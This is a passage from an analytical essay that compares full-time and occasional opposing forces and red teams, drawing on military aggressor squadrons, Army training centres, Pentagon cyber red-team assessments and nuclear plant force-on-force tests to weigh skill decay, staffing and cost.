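The board also describes a civilian case at General Motors. The company was spending more than $3 billion a year on warranty repairs, and a third of the repairs failed, so it began putting its mechanics through a comprehensive course. After four years half of them had taken it, and the company could find no difference between their repairs and those of mechanics who hadn't. General Motors believed that cars had become so reliable that a mechanic might not see the same fault again for months, and would have forgotten the lesson by then. The course may also have been bad. The company seems to have compared mechanics only on the job and not on the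 day they finished the course, so it couldn't tell whether they had forgotten the material or never learned it.

Red teams have many skills of this sort. A full-time attacker may use stolen passwords every week but exploit a flaw in an obscure industrial controller only once a year. Even full-time attackers therefore get only episodic practice at some skills.

Live practice can also become too expensive to repeat. Ault recommended that each Navy fighter pilot fire four live missiles a year. According to War on the Rocks, the modern fleet fires about one a year for every eight pilots, or one thirty-second of that rate. Pilots now practice with simulators and training software instead, and modern missiles are easier to use than those of the 1960s, so the cut may have done little harm. But missile counts measure only practice, so they don't show whether simulated shots maintain a pilot's skill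 as well as live ones.

### Forgetting and rotation in whole units

The Army's version of Top Gun is the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, where units have fought mock battles against a dedicated opposing force since 1981. The Defense Science Board reports that in about 1987, two weeks there multiplied the likelihood of winning an engagement by 30 for light infantry platoons, 15 for teams that combined different arms, and five for regiments and brigades. The figures cover 237 platoons, 58 teams, and 428 regiments and brigades.

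The board doesn't say whether the factor of 30 applies to the probability of winning or to the odds. If it applies to the probability, the platoons must have started with a chance of about 3 per cent or less, because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. If it applies to the odds, a platoon that began by winning one fight in four would end by winning ten in eleven.

The Army also took these measurements at the training site. Platoons that fight the same enemy in the same desert for two weeks learn that enemy's habits and the terrain as well as general combat skills, and only the general skills will carry over to a war.

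Units then go home and lose much of the gain. The "bathtub" curve of readiness in the Defense Science Board's 2003 study combines two kinds of loss. People forget skills over about three months, and people and units rotate over a cycle of two to three years.

Suppose that three months is a time constant in the engineering sense, so that people keep 37 per cent of their gain after three months and 14 per cent after six, and that members leave at a steady rate after an average stay of two and a half years. After six months, about 82 per cent of the original members remain, and the unit keeps 0.82 × 14 per cent, or about 11 per cent, of its gain. Forgetting accounts for nearly all of the loss, and rotation adds only three percentage points.

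Rotation matters much more when the unit trains again. After a year, a third of the members have left, and their replacements need the whole course, while those who stayed can relearn quickly. A ten-person red team with the same turnover would start its yearly exercise with three or four people who had never done the work with the team.

More frequent visits to a training centre would help, but they cost a lot. *The 20th-Century Revolution in Military Training* (2010), a later account of the same reforms, calls such large-scale exercises "expensive and episodic" and says the forces that do take part can't attend often enough to prevent skill decay.

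### From pilots to attackers

All of these records measure the people in training. The opposing force at a training centre is much closer to a standing red team, but none of the comparisons scored its performance over time, so they all rely on the assumption that it stayed equally good. If it performed poorly for a fortnight, the visiting unit would appear to have improved.

The limited evidence about the opposing forces is informal. Navy pilots returning from combat in 1972 said that fighting MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". That is high praise for the instructors, but the Navy had picked experienced combat pilots, who may have been excellent before they ever played the enemy. By 1999 mostly reservists flew the Navy's adversary aircraft, and they had to qualify formally for the role within a week of flying. The Navy evidently thought the skill was perishable,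 but the rule doesn't show whether or how fast it faded.

Selection makes it hard to tell how much any group of veterans has learned. Records from earlier wars show that a novice had less than an even chance of winning a first decisive air fight, while a pilot with five victories had a 95 per cent chance of winning the next. Practice could explain the difference, but so could the deaths of weaker pilots. If half of all pilots won 90 per cent of their fights and the other half won 10 per cent, nine out of ten survivors of a first fight would be from the better half. The average chance of winning would be 50 per cent among all pilots and 82 per cent among the survivors, even if nobody had learned anything. The Defense Science Board took Top Gun as proof that learning accounts for much of the real effect. A standing red team could also look strong for either reason, since people who are bad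 at breaking into systems are less likely to stay in the job.

The Fallon pilots were told what to hit and how to hit it, whereas a red team has to find the weakness itself. A bombing run is also over in moments, so a clumsy start hurts a pilot's performance far more than it hurts an intruder's on a long engagement. For these reasons, 45 days should not be used as an estimate of how long a hacker's skill lasts.

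The records do support the more modest inference that a full-time job isn't enough to keep a skill sharp. The Navy's pilots were full-time professionals, yet they lost the accuracy they had gained at Fallon. Members of a standing red team may well lose their less common techniques in the same way if routine work fills the year, and an episodic team that rehearses the right technique the week before an exercise could beat them at it.

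Training centres could directly measure how fast attackers' skills fade, because their instrumented ranges already record who hit whom. They could score opposing-force pilots on their first missions back after a few months in another job, and compare those scores with the same pilots' earlier ones.

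## What happened when armed forces kept, cut or borrowed their opposing forces

Since 1972 the US Air Force has built up full-time opposing-force squadrons, disbanded them, borrowed pilots from combat units to play the enemy, rebuilt the squadrons, hired contractors, and then replaced the contractors at its main training range with its own pilots. These changes can serve as a natural experiment because they varied the staffing much as a researcher would have done on purpose. However, the figures mostly cover aircraft, flying hours and dollars, and rarely how well the trainees fought afterwards.

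### How a pilot becomes an aggressor

Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Welch (2007), in *Arctic Vipers to Siberian Snipers*, said the job of his new aggressor squadron in Alaska was to "know, teach and replicate the threat".

Each aggressor pilot specialises in one part of the threat. The War Zone's *Inside The Air Force's Elite Aggressor Program* is an interview with Lieutenant Colonel Jan Stahl, who joined the 65th Aggressor Squadron at Nellis in 2009 and specialised in radar-guided air-to-air missiles. He examined real missiles that technicians had taken apart, compared notes with CIA and Air Force analysts, and went to trade shows in China, Russia and Belarus. This took several years, during which he also had to maintain a basic knowledge of other enemy weapons.

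According to Barton's *The history of the USAF Aggressors*, a pilot earns certification by studying a subject intensively and then briefing the whole squadron on it. Those who pass receive a Russian rouble coin, which intelligence staff can also earn.

The teaching requirement affects whom the squadrons choose. When Stahl joined, candidates had to be highly experienced instructors, and the aggressors vetted each one. They wanted people who cared more about explaining a defeat to the losing pilot than about winning every fight. As with the Top Gun instructors, this selection makes it hard to tell how much of the aggressors' skill comes from playing the enemy.

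Pilots replicate the threat by flying an American aircraft as if they had the enemy's equipment, training and orders. During the Cold War, some of them could draw on direct experience of enemy aircraft. They flew at Nellis two or three days a week and spent the rest of their duty time at a secret site in Nevada, flying MiGs that the United States had quietly acquired.

Their successors usually have to work from intelligence. To imitate China's J-20 stealth fighter, Stahl says, aggressors study what kind of person China recruits to fly it, what those pilots flew before and which situations they train for. He admits that some of this is guesswork. No other country trains as much with stealth fighters as the United States does, so nobody has seen how an enemy pilot would react to them.

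The aggressors also have to decide which version of the enemy to play. In The War Zone's *Air Force Aggressors More Relevant Than Ever At 50*, the commander of the 64th squadron said his pilots present the deadliest course of action an enemy could take, rather than the most likely one. That is sensible for training, but a visiting commander whose squadron loses half its fights against the deadliest enemy still doesn't know how it would do against a typical one.

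Certification mostly tests knowledge. Stahl describes it as a process that a pilot completes, so it probably does little to show whether the pilot can still fly as an adversary after six months in another job. The squadrons seem to rely on constant flying for that. They also try to limit turnover. The 706th Fighter Squadron, a reserve unit at Nellis that Stahl later commanded, recruits experienced instructors as they leave active duty and lends them back to the active units there.

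### Cutting the squadrons and borrowing pilots

The Air Force had four aggressor squadrons by 1976, two at Nellis, one in Britain and one in the Philippines. The Defense Science Board lists 24 aircraft for each in 1989, or 96 in all. *Military Air Support* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, gives a total of 72 for the 1980s. By December 1999 the Air Force had only eight to ten dedicated F-16s, a cut of roughly nine-tenths from either figure.

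The cut began in 1989 and 1990, as the threat from the Soviet Union, which the squadrons had been imitating, was receding. The later results are hard to interpret because the Air Force lost most of its practice opponents just as its likely real opponents became weaker.

The Air Force still needed an enemy for its large exercises. At Red Flag, the mock air war held at Nellis, combat squadrons now supplied most of the enemy aircraft and their pilots. The Board objected that the borrowed aircraft were the same types that the trainees flew, the fault that had led the Air Force to create aggressors after Vietnam. It also objected that the borrowed pilots received "negative training", practice that makes people worse at their own job. A pilot who spends a fortnight using an enemy's tactics practises habits that would be wrong in a real war.

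Negative training is plausible, but the Board didn't measure it. In its summary of the training centres' decline, the Board said that nobody had quantified the effect on proficiency. It didn't compare the borrowed pilots' scores before and after their loan, or the trainees' results against borrowed opponents with their results against dedicated ones.

Auditors later measured how much flying time borrowing takes up. Hawaii's only fighters are F-22s, the Air Force's most expensive, so F-22 pilots there have to play the enemy for one another at reduced capability. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported GAO's finding that adversary flying took up 55 per cent of all F-22 sorties in 2017. The Air Force regarded those flights as useful only for keeping up basic flying skills. An hour in an F-22 cost $62,000, about three times as much as an hour in an F-16 ($19,000) and seven times as much as one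 in a T-38 ($9,000), the small training jet that the first aggressors flew in 1972.

GAO recommended that the Air Force find more chances for F-22 pilots to practise their main mission, possibly by bringing in more outside adversaries. These figures show that the pilots lost a good deal of practice time, but not how much skill they lost as a result.

A company that borrows its own engineers for an occasional red-team exercise also loses their working time. Negative training, in which people pick up habits that hurt them in their regular jobs, is probably less of a danger for these engineers. An engineer who spends two weeks breaking into the company's network learns something useful about defending it, while a fighter pilot learns less from flying with half the radar switched off to imitate an enemy aircraft.

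The Navy instead came to rely mostly on part-time reservists. In 1994 it had four active-duty adversary squadrons, each with more than 20 aircraft. By the end of 1999 it had 23 old aircraft, flown mostly by reservists who qualified under the one-week rule and stayed in the adversary role. Air Force pilots on loan flew full-time, which makes them look more like a standing team, but they played the enemy only some of the time. The Navy reservists may well have spent more hours in that role.

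Nobody seems to have measured how the two compare, so the Navy's rule is promising but unproven. An organisation could copy it cheaply by leaving out any occasional attacker who fails a practice break-in the week before an engagement.

### Contractors at Nellis

Between 2003 and 2007 the Air Force rebuilt two aggressor squadrons at Nellis and set up a third in Alaska. It closed one of the Nellis squadrons, the 65th, in 2014 because of budget cuts. Nellis was immediately short of aggressors and had to pull fighters from other bases to support the Weapons School, its advanced course for instructors, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the following year.

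In 2015 the Air Force began a one-year trial with Draken International, a company that flies retired military jets. The first contract was worth up to $4.5 million. The Air Force extended it, and in 2018 signed another worth up to $280 million. Stahl says that the aggressors at Nellis could meet only about 70 per cent of the demand, and that the contractors were meant to add numbers first and improve in quality over several years. Air Force aggressors led the missions that included contractors, and also ran the reviews afterwards.

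The arrangement at Nellis ended in 2022. That May, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, Lieutenant General David Nahom told a Senate committee that the contracts "aren't very effective" for the most advanced training there. He called similar contracts "very effective" at the schools where new pilots learn to fly fighters. A Nevada senator worried about the gap the company would leave and said contractors were supplying 63 per cent of aggressor hours.

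GAO had looked at 47 official assessments of such contractors from 2015 to 2020 and found that every rating was satisfactory or better. This doesn't contradict Nahom, because the assessments recorded whether a company had met its contract, chiefly by bringing the agreed aircraft to the agreed place for the agreed number of hours. Nahom complained that those aircraft no longer resembled the threat. He said the Air Force hadn't needed a stealth adversary five or six years earlier, but China now had stealth fighters and Draken was flying Skyhawks and Mirages.

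The contractors' aircraft had become obsolete. The trial provides very little evidence about whether hired attackers lose their skills, because these pilots had a continuing contract to play the enemy and were probably in good practice. Although they were outside contractors, they worked much like a standing team. Similarly, a company that drops its security consultants because their tools are ten years old would be wrong to conclude that consultants are worse attackers than employees.

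Neither the ratings nor the general's testimony included a score for the trainees. Air Force officials told GAO that crews fill in a form after each exercise recording whether the mission met its training objectives, so the data for a score may exist. An analyst could compare the forms from missions against contractors with those from missions against Air Force aggressors. The missions compared would have to be equally difficult, because the Air Force gave contractors much of the simpler work.

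The 65th returned in June 2022 with early-model F-35 stealth fighters. The squadron's commander told The War Zone that F-35s had been playing the enemy since the aircraft entered service, but that his squadron could do it professionally and to one standard. At the ceremony marking its return, the general in charge of Air Combat Command said he still had to borrow some of the stealth fighters at five bases every day to imitate Chinese ones.

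The squadron was still doing this work in 2026. DVIDS's *Red Flag-Nellis 26-1 taxi and take offs* (2026) shows one of its F-35s at a Red Flag exercise in February, and Nellis Air Force Base (2026) published a photograph of another taking off in April. The 65th Aggressor Squadron is the world's only dedicated aggressor unit with F-35As, according to the base's page about it.

In 2021 the Air Force planned to provide 90,000 adversary sorties a year without contractors by 2030. It planned to have about 30 F-16s and 11 F-35s at Nellis for this work. If each aircraft flew once every working day, 250 days a year, they would provide about 10,000 sorties, or 11 per cent of the total. Other squadrons, training jets and perhaps drones would have to supply the rest, so a good deal of borrowing looks unavoidable.

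### The case against a full-time enemy

Dedicated opponents are expensive. In 1999, 18 F-16s to play the enemy would have cost the Navy $638 million, or about $35 million each. Modernising the electronic-warfare equipment at Fallon would have cost a further $300 million over ten years, and the Board estimated that the range would by then be imitating a ten-year-old threat.

But going without dedicated opponents has its own costs, as the F-22 figures show. Contractors may be cheaper than either option. In fiscal year 2020 the Air Force committed almost $117 million for 9,004 contractor hours at its fighter schools, or about $13,000 an hour, and expected this to produce 51 extra pilots. The military and contract figures don't count costs in the same way, so small differences between them mean little. Still, there is a fair case for hiring contractors to fly against beginners, who don't yet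 need to face an imitation J-20.

A more damaging criticism concerns the aircraft. Major Branden Felker, a former pilot in the 64th, compared its F-16s with modern Chinese and Russian fighters before the F-35s arrived. The F-16s had an older type of radar, no helmet-mounted sight and no infrared sensor for finding other aircraft, and only half had a data link. They were also too easy to detect by radar. Felker put an F-16's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, at about 5 square metres, when a realistic modern opponent should have at most 0.5.

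The distance at which a given radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of its radar cross-section, so a tenfold difference in cross-section multiplies the distance by about 1.8. A trainee's radar that could detect the realistic opponent at 50 miles would detect the F-16 at nearly 90. A squadron that trains only against F-16s gets used to having those extra 40 miles in which to react. Felker warns that such shortfalls can teach false lessons and distort judgements of whether a unit is ready for war.

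Skilled pilots can make up for some of this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Aggressors* (2017), aggressors in cheap F-5s beat the new F-15 so often in early encounters in the 1970s that some in Congress considered buying F-5s instead. The F-15 pilots improved once they had practised against different aircraft. Pilots could still learn a great deal from a close dogfight against a good pilot in an agile jet. But skill can't make an F-16 harder to see on radar, so the criticism carries more weight now that many fights begin at long range.

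Felker wanted to modernise the aggressors rather than abolish them. He proposed buying new radars first, at about $3.2 million each, then data links, infrared sensors and helmet sights, and eventually a fleet of stealthy drones. He also pointed out that not every aircraft needs every feature. All of them need a modern radar, for example, but only a few have to imitate a very high, very fast attacker.

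The F-35s solve the visibility problem for now, but they could become outdated in the same way. In The War Zone's *F-35 Stealth Fighters Are Revolutionizing The USAF's Aggressor Force*, the 65th's commander said he expected upgrades only after every combat unit had received them. A full-time red team that gets new equipment last can keep up its skills and still fall behind the enemy it is supposed to imitate.

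Trainees may also learn to predict a full-time opponent. Weapons School students are probably the most likely to do so, since the school takes up most of the aggressors' time at Nellis. A squadron that visits for a short exercise has less chance to learn the aggressors' habits. The 65th aims to present a standard version of each threat, which makes results easier to compare but may make the threat easier to anticipate.

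Aggressors try to vary their tactics. Stahl gives the example of sending fighters forward while the ground missile batteries stay silent, then pulling the fighters back and switching on every battery at once. Borrowed pilots do little to make the opposition less predictable, since they learned the same tactics as the people they are fighting. A training centre could test how much this predictability matters by bringing in a second, equally skilled opposing force that the trainees had never met. If the trainees did much worse against it, part of their earlier success came from knowing their usual opponents.

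Live opponents can't reproduce some parts of the threat. The newest missiles can fly further than the Nevada range is long, and the Air Force doesn't want foreign observers to see everything its stealth fighters can do, so it is moving more of this training into simulators. The Board had earlier found that one simulator could realistically cover 80 to 85 per cent of complex air-combat tasks.

### What the combat record can show

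Air & Space Forces Magazine called the aggressors' success "indisputable" because no Air Force aircraft had lost a dogfight in dozens of engagements since the programme began. But that record includes the 1990s, when the aggressors had almost disappeared, so it can't show what difference keeping or cutting them makes.

Better aircraft explain at least part of the record. The magazine credits the F-15 with more than 100 victories and no losses across American and foreign service, so pilots from other air forces contributed to that record. Weak opponents probably explain some of the rest.

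The 1991 Gulf War is somewhat better evidence. The aggressors made their last trip in 1990, shortly before the old squadrons disbanded, to prepare a Florida fighter unit that was about to leave for Saudi Arabia. The pilots who fought in the war had therefore trained while the Air Force still had a large opposing force, and many said afterwards that combat had been less stressful than Red Flag. But this was only their impression, and no comparable group went to war without the training. Any harm from the later cuts would have shown in pilots who trained after 1990, and they fought few air battles.

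The Army may have had a cleaner natural experiment in 2005, when the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, its permanent opposing force at Fort Irwin, went to Iraq and other soldiers took over as the enemy. Visiting units still fought on the same ground. If they won more often against the substitutes than against the regiment, the permanent force was probably the better opponent. But an analyst would have to allow for changes in the exercises, which had shifted from tank battles towards fighting insurgents.

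The regiment's return would be just as informative. Its first few battles against visiting units would show how much skill it had lost in a year of other work, and the following months would show how quickly it recovered. The Marine Corps has often had one unit play the enemy for another, and it could run a similar test by comparing each unit's first days in the role with its last.

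## Year-round and exercise-only cyber red teams in the US Defense Department

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has sent cyber red teams into the military's own networks both for short exercises and for months at a time. Most of these tests take place at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American forces in a region such as the Pacific or for a function such as transport. Both formats drew on the same pool of attackers, which makes the comparison more useful here than the history of the aggressor squadrons. (The years below are US fiscal years, which end in September.)

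### A week or two each year

In 2003 Congress told the office to assess the security of the commands' networks every year. The office did this during exercises the commands were already holding for other reasons. A red team played a hostile state for the length of the exercise and then left. Most exercises lasted one or two weeks, and some only five days. DOT&E's account of 2017 describes five days as barely enough for a command to confirm that it can do its basic work, even without a cyber-attack.

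Exercise planners had good reason to restrain the red team. A large exercise cost $8 million to $18 million, according to DOT&E, while the cyber assessment usually cost $400,000 to $800,000. If the attackers shut down the headquarters network on the second day, they could waste most of what the command had paid for.

In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, ordered every command to test its critical missions against realistic cyber-attacks within three years. DOT&E reported that planners began to expect red teams, but that the commands didn't treat exercises as a time to practise cyber defence and severely limited the attacks. Budget cuts then shrank or cancelled many exercises. Ten years after the order, DOT&E found that planners still seldom allowed attacks with realistic effects.

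### Permission to stay

In 2013 the office and Pacific Command agreed that the department could no longer accept just one round of cyber training and assessment a year. They replaced it with the Cyber Readiness Campaign, a series of smaller events that leads up to a full exercise. Some events help defenders tune their sensors, while others take senior officers through a crisis on paper. Teams can also use a separate practice network for attacks that would be too risky on a real one.

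The Persistent Cyber Opposing Force, drawn from existing red teams, plays the enemy throughout such a campaign. A command first signs standing ground rules that allow the red team to work on its networks all year. Pacific Command and Northern Command had signed by 2016. That year DOT&E listed ten ordinary exercise assessments and two readiness campaigns. For 2017 it listed twelve campaigns, and it now called the long-running work Persistent Cyber Operations.

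### What "more than a decade" of exercises missed

The office's best-known claim for the persistent force is that it found serious vulnerabilities that "more than a decade" of short exercises had missed. This is less surprising given how little time those exercises gave red teams on the networks. A command that held one two-week exercise a year from 2003 to 2015 would have had a red team on its networks for 26 weeks in all. One persistent operation in 2023 lasted about as long, six months. A persistent team could therefore match thirteen years of exercises in half a year without being more skilled.

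Splitting the work into short visits also leaves less time for attacks. If a team needs a week to learn its way around the network each time it arrives, thirteen two-week visits would leave 13 weeks for attacks, while one six-month operation would leave 25.

Some of the vulnerabilities may also have been new, so earlier red teams could not have found them. DOT&E gives an example from 2020, when the department rushed out a remote-work system at the start of the pandemic. The persistent teams found faults in its configuration that could have let an adversary into the commands' unclassified networks. A team that came once a year might have found the same faults, but months later.

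DOT&E says that red teams also faced extensive limits in its early assessments, and that these limits had eased by 2016. The claim therefore compares long, recent and fairly free operations with short, older and tightly controlled exercises.

A comparison within a single year avoids some of these problems. DOT&E reported that in 2017 some teams had more time than others to plan and carry out their attacks, and that those teams often found more vulnerabilities and better understood what they would mean for military operations. But nobody assigned the extra time at random, and network size also mattered. Defenders did best on small headquarters networks with a few hundred users, while red teams easily went unnoticed on large ones such as the Air Force's, which had about 800,000. If the longer operations took place mainly on large networks, the attackers would probably have found more vulnerabilities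 even without the extra time.

All of this evidence comes from the office that created the persistent force and helped pay for its operations. In the report that announced the finding, the office recommended that every command use the force. The detailed results are classified, so outsiders can't check whether the persistent teams found more per week of work or only more in total.

The office is still worth taking seriously, because its reports include much that reflects badly on the programme, such as how little of the persistent work was really persistent. Congress also put a provision on persistent operations for missile-defence networks into its defence act for 2023, and DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for 2024 lists that provision as complete. Congress's interest is weak corroboration, however, since it probably relied on the office's advice.

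### Growth without enough attackers

The persistent work spread to more commands over the following years, while the shortage of skilled people continued.

| Year | Where persistent teams worked | Staffing problem reported that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two commands with standing ground rules | Demand for red teams had more than doubled in seven years |
| 2017 | Three commands | Clashes and delays in scheduling tests |
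| 2018 | Several commands | No time or money to develop new tools |
| 2020 | Six commands | Too few experts to expand or to imitate the most advanced threats |
| 2021 | Six commands | Too few planners and operators |
| 2022 | Four commands, the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency | Experienced operators leaving for private firms |
| 2023 | Seven commands | Heavy losses of mid-level and master-level operators |

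Cyber tests and assessments of all kinds fell from 114 in 2019 to 69 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, according to DOT&E. The persistent teams still had their busiest year so far because they could work remotely. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office ran most of the persistent teams' operations, with help from an Air Force squadron.

In the next year's account, *Cyber Assessment Program*, which covers 2021, DOT&E admitted that the operations at the six commands had been more "part-time" than persistent. The commands gave permission all year, but the attackers worked only intermittently. Such a team may have hardly more practice or continuity than one that visits for exercises.

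In 2022 the office reorganised the work around military missions that span several commands. A 2018 assessment shows why this could matter. DOT&E reported that one red team's success at one command allowed a separate team to attack another command that trusted the first. A two-week test of either command alone would probably have missed the connection.

By 2023 the year-round and exercise-only formats had begun to merge. Three red teams spent about six months preparing for linked exercises at Indo-Pacific Command (the renamed Pacific Command) and Transportation Command, each working on assigned parts of the networks. DOT&E explains that under the programme's new procedure, persistent teams give the exercise red team the access they have gained, so it can begin from inside the network. The office planned to offer this support to every command once a year.

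### Skill, time, permission or intelligence

The persistent force may have done better because its members were in better practice, had more time on the network, worked under fewer restrictions, or had better intelligence about real adversaries. The evidence in public reports is strongest for time on the network, but a command that signs standing ground rules grants more time and loosens restrictions together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

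Better intelligence probably explains less of the difference. The teams in the six-month operation of 2023 used real intelligence about cyber threats to choose specific targets, but the office supplied intelligence specialists for ordinary exercises too. It also complained that much of the information about advanced adversaries was too highly classified for the assessment teams to use fully, which would have limited both formats.

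The case for practised skill is even weaker, because the red teams kept working between exercises. The Army team that later ran most of the persistent work took part in more than 200 events in 2018, so its members were practising constantly under both formats. The public reports don't track whether individual attackers improved during long operations or got worse between short ones.

The persistent teams may still have had more skilled people to draw on. In 2016 the office also created an Advanced Cyber Opposing Force, whose specialists helped plan and carry out persistent operations. If those specialists found the vulnerabilities that earlier teams had missed, the improvement came from recruitment rather than year-round practice.

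DOT&E seems to have expected only a limited benefit from persistent operations. When it described the gap between its red teams and advanced adversaries in 2022, it expected these operations to reduce the part caused by too little time on the network. It didn't predict the same for tools or tactics, which are much closer to what people usually mean by skill.

The new practice of handing over access could help separate these causes. If exercise teams that start inside a network achieve as much as the persistent teams under the same rules, their main handicap was probably a lack of time to get in. If the persistent teams still do better, they may be more skilled or may know the network better. The office could find out which by sending them to a command they had never attacked, alongside an exercise team that was also new there.

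Such a comparison needs consistent records of what each team tried and how long it took. Red teams had traditionally collected this information by hand, and in 2022 the office set up a group to automate the work. The office may therefore have the data by now, even if the results stay classified.

### How full-time attackers fall behind

The Army team's 200 events in 2018 come to about four a week. According to DOT&E, the team met or exceeded its goals for imitating the threat in most of them, but it needed more time to succeed in a growing number. DOT&E attributed this to improved network defences and to the team having too little time to prepare the range of attacks that the adversary it was imitating would use.

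A heavy workload can also narrow what a permanent team practises. In 2018 simple attacks still threatened missions too often, and a team with four jobs a week has little reason to try harder attacks when simple ones work. Its skill at harder techniques may then decline, as the Navy pilots' bombing accuracy did after Fallon, while real adversaries invent new techniques. This account goes a little beyond the reports, which describe the lost training time and the lack of new tools but don't measure performance on particular techniques.

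The problem becomes visible when simple attacks stop working. DOT&E found that in 2022, red teams at two or more commands couldn't break into the headquarters networks, or couldn't move around in them even when the command gave them access. The office credited better defences, probably correctly, since it had reported steady improvement against low-level and mid-level threats for years. But it also considered its red teams far weaker than the most advanced adversaries, so their failure is poor evidence that such an adversary would fail.

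Private firms kept hiring skilled people away after 2016. In 2018, master-level attackers left for jobs with higher pay or less travel, and by 2022 they could earn high salaries while working from home. Long operations run remotely may help a little with retention because they require less travel.

Each departure also leaves the same work to fewer people, which gives them another reason to leave. The best teams were overscheduled and overwhelmed in 2018, so the people best qualified to teach probably had the least time for it. Sometimes no red team was available for an assessment.

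In 2023 DOT&E reported that the teams had lost many of their journeymen and masters over several years, and that replacing them would take many years. Journeymen are the mid-level operators who would normally become the next masters, so losing them makes masters harder to replace. If, for example, the teams lose two masters a year and each replacement takes five years to train, they must keep ten people in training. If a fifth of the trainees also leave each year, only about a third will finish, so the teams must start about six people a year and keep roughly twenty in training.

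Adding persistent operations may get more out of each attacker, as the office believes, because a team that already has access doesn't have to break in again for every test. But it won't solve the shortage, because these operations still need experienced people for months at a time and the requests for short tests don't stop. An organisation that copies the format should probably set aside hours for learning new attacks, since long operations and short tests can otherwise fill the whole year.

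### The cuts of 2025 and after

The programme was still active in 2024. The office reported to Congress on persistent operations that January, and in May the Pentagon's chief information officer issued a policy on what its cyber red teams may do (Edwards, 2024, *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams*). DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* also has a chapter on the Cyber Assessment Program, which includes the persistent operations.

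In May 2025 an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which draws on a GAO review. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year.

The office also reduced its oversight of weapons programmes. It had 173 on its oversight list in May 2025 and removed 90 after the order, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some of those had been cancelled or merged with others, so the figure overstates the loss of oversight. GAO also found gaps in expertise, including in electronic warfare.

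These cuts didn't directly remove any attackers, because the red teams belong mostly to the armed services and defence agencies. But the office paid for red teams to take part in exercises and helped to plan the assessments. The loss of its staff and contractors could easily reduce the number of long operations, because a shortage of planners as well as operators had made persistent operations "part-time" in 2021.

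Another possible reduction is in the Army's budget. HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a summary of a budget line, reports that the 2026 plan ends that line's funding for the Army Acquisition Red Team, which had supported persistent operations at the commands. The stated reason is a "transition", so the Army may have moved the money rather than cut it.

In the annual report for 2025 that it sent to Congress on 13 March 2026, DOT&E (2026) says the Cyber Assessment Program is still working with Cyber Command to find ways to assess the command's global infrastructure. The statement, in the chapter on Cyber Command's main set of systems, shows that the programme survived the cuts in some form, but not how many persistent operations it still ran. If DOT&E has too few people left to plan these operations, the commands could go back to testing for a week or two each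 year, even if the red teams keep all their attackers.

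## Attack tests on a legal schedule: nuclear plants and banks

An organisation can test a target rarely and still use attackers who practise often, such as consultants who move from one client to the next. The law requires attack tests about every three years at nuclear plants in the United States and at many large banks in the European Union.

### How a mock attack on a nuclear plant works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has run mock attacks on them since 1982, according to its inspector general. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that in 2005 Congress required the NRC to hold these force-on-force exercises at every plant at least once every three years, with attackers from outside the plant.

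The attackers try to reach a "target set", a group of safety equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. Both sides fire blanks, and laser gear records the hits. A second shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

An inspection takes two separate weeks at the plant. The gap between those weeks is two weeks and will grow to three in 2027. In the first week, NRC inspectors tour the site, study its defence plan and write attack scenarios. The attackers use the gap to turn the scenarios into a detailed mission and rehearse it, and they attack in the second week. They are probably in practice already, though a team that wasn't would need a refresher of this kind. The NRC ran 17 inspections at power plants in 2025, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Two teams share the work,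 so with an even split each would attack a plant about every six weeks.

Plant staff receive the attackers' plan in advance so that they can organise the exercise, and they can object to anything they consider unrealistic. But the guards who will do the fighting aren't supposed to know what is coming. In one of the three inspections observed for GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), congressional auditors noticed a lapse in secrecy that may have helped the guards.

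### The threat that the attackers may imitate

The attackers have to stay within the design basis threat, the NRC's description of the attack that a plant must be able to defeat. It sets the number of attackers, their training, and the weapons and tactics they can use. The exact numbers are secret. The NRC wrote the first version in the late 1970s, added vehicle bombs after two incidents in 1993, and assumed a larger attacking force from April 2003. In 2007 it added attackers who split into several teams and enter from several points.

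The design basis threat is less severe than the worst attack that could happen. Under a rule from 1967, plant owners don't have to defend against an "enemy of the United States". NRC officials say the rule was meant to cover an attack by Cuba on a plant in Florida. The NRC didn't use this rule to exclude groups such as al-Qaeda in 2003, but it said private guards can't reasonably be expected to stop every threat, including attacks from the air.

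GAO found the process for revising the threat generally logical, but it objected to how some weapons were left out. NRC staff removed several after the industry complained, partly about the cost of defending against them. NRC officials told GAO that they had changed their minds after further analysis of the intelligence. The commissioners also left out two weapons that their own staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against a plant. GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what a private guard force can handle, but the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what that was.

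Better attackers can't fix this limit on coverage. If the NRC leaves a weapon off the list, its exercises can't show whether a plant would survive an attack with that weapon.

It also takes years to test every site against a new version of the threat. Plants had to be ready for the 2003 version by the end of October 2004, but a year later the NRC had held mock attacks at only 20 of 65 sites. The attackers may have been very well practiced by then, but most plants had never faced the new threat in an exercise.

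### From local attackers to a travelling team

By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the attackers had won at 27 of them, or 47 per cent, according to Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. They won even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has campaigned on plant security for decades, says the industry then pushed the NRC to close the programme. The NRC closed it that summer and restored it after dissenting staff went to the press.

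In 2003 GAO recommended that the NRC use attackers trained in terrorist tactics. This suggests that the earlier teams, assembled locally for one plant's exercise, often lacked such training. Lyman describes the earlier teams more favourably, saying that in the 1990s the NRC supplied the attackers and had help from Special Forces contractors. In November 2004 the NRC began using a composite adversary force, a trained team that travels from plant to plant.

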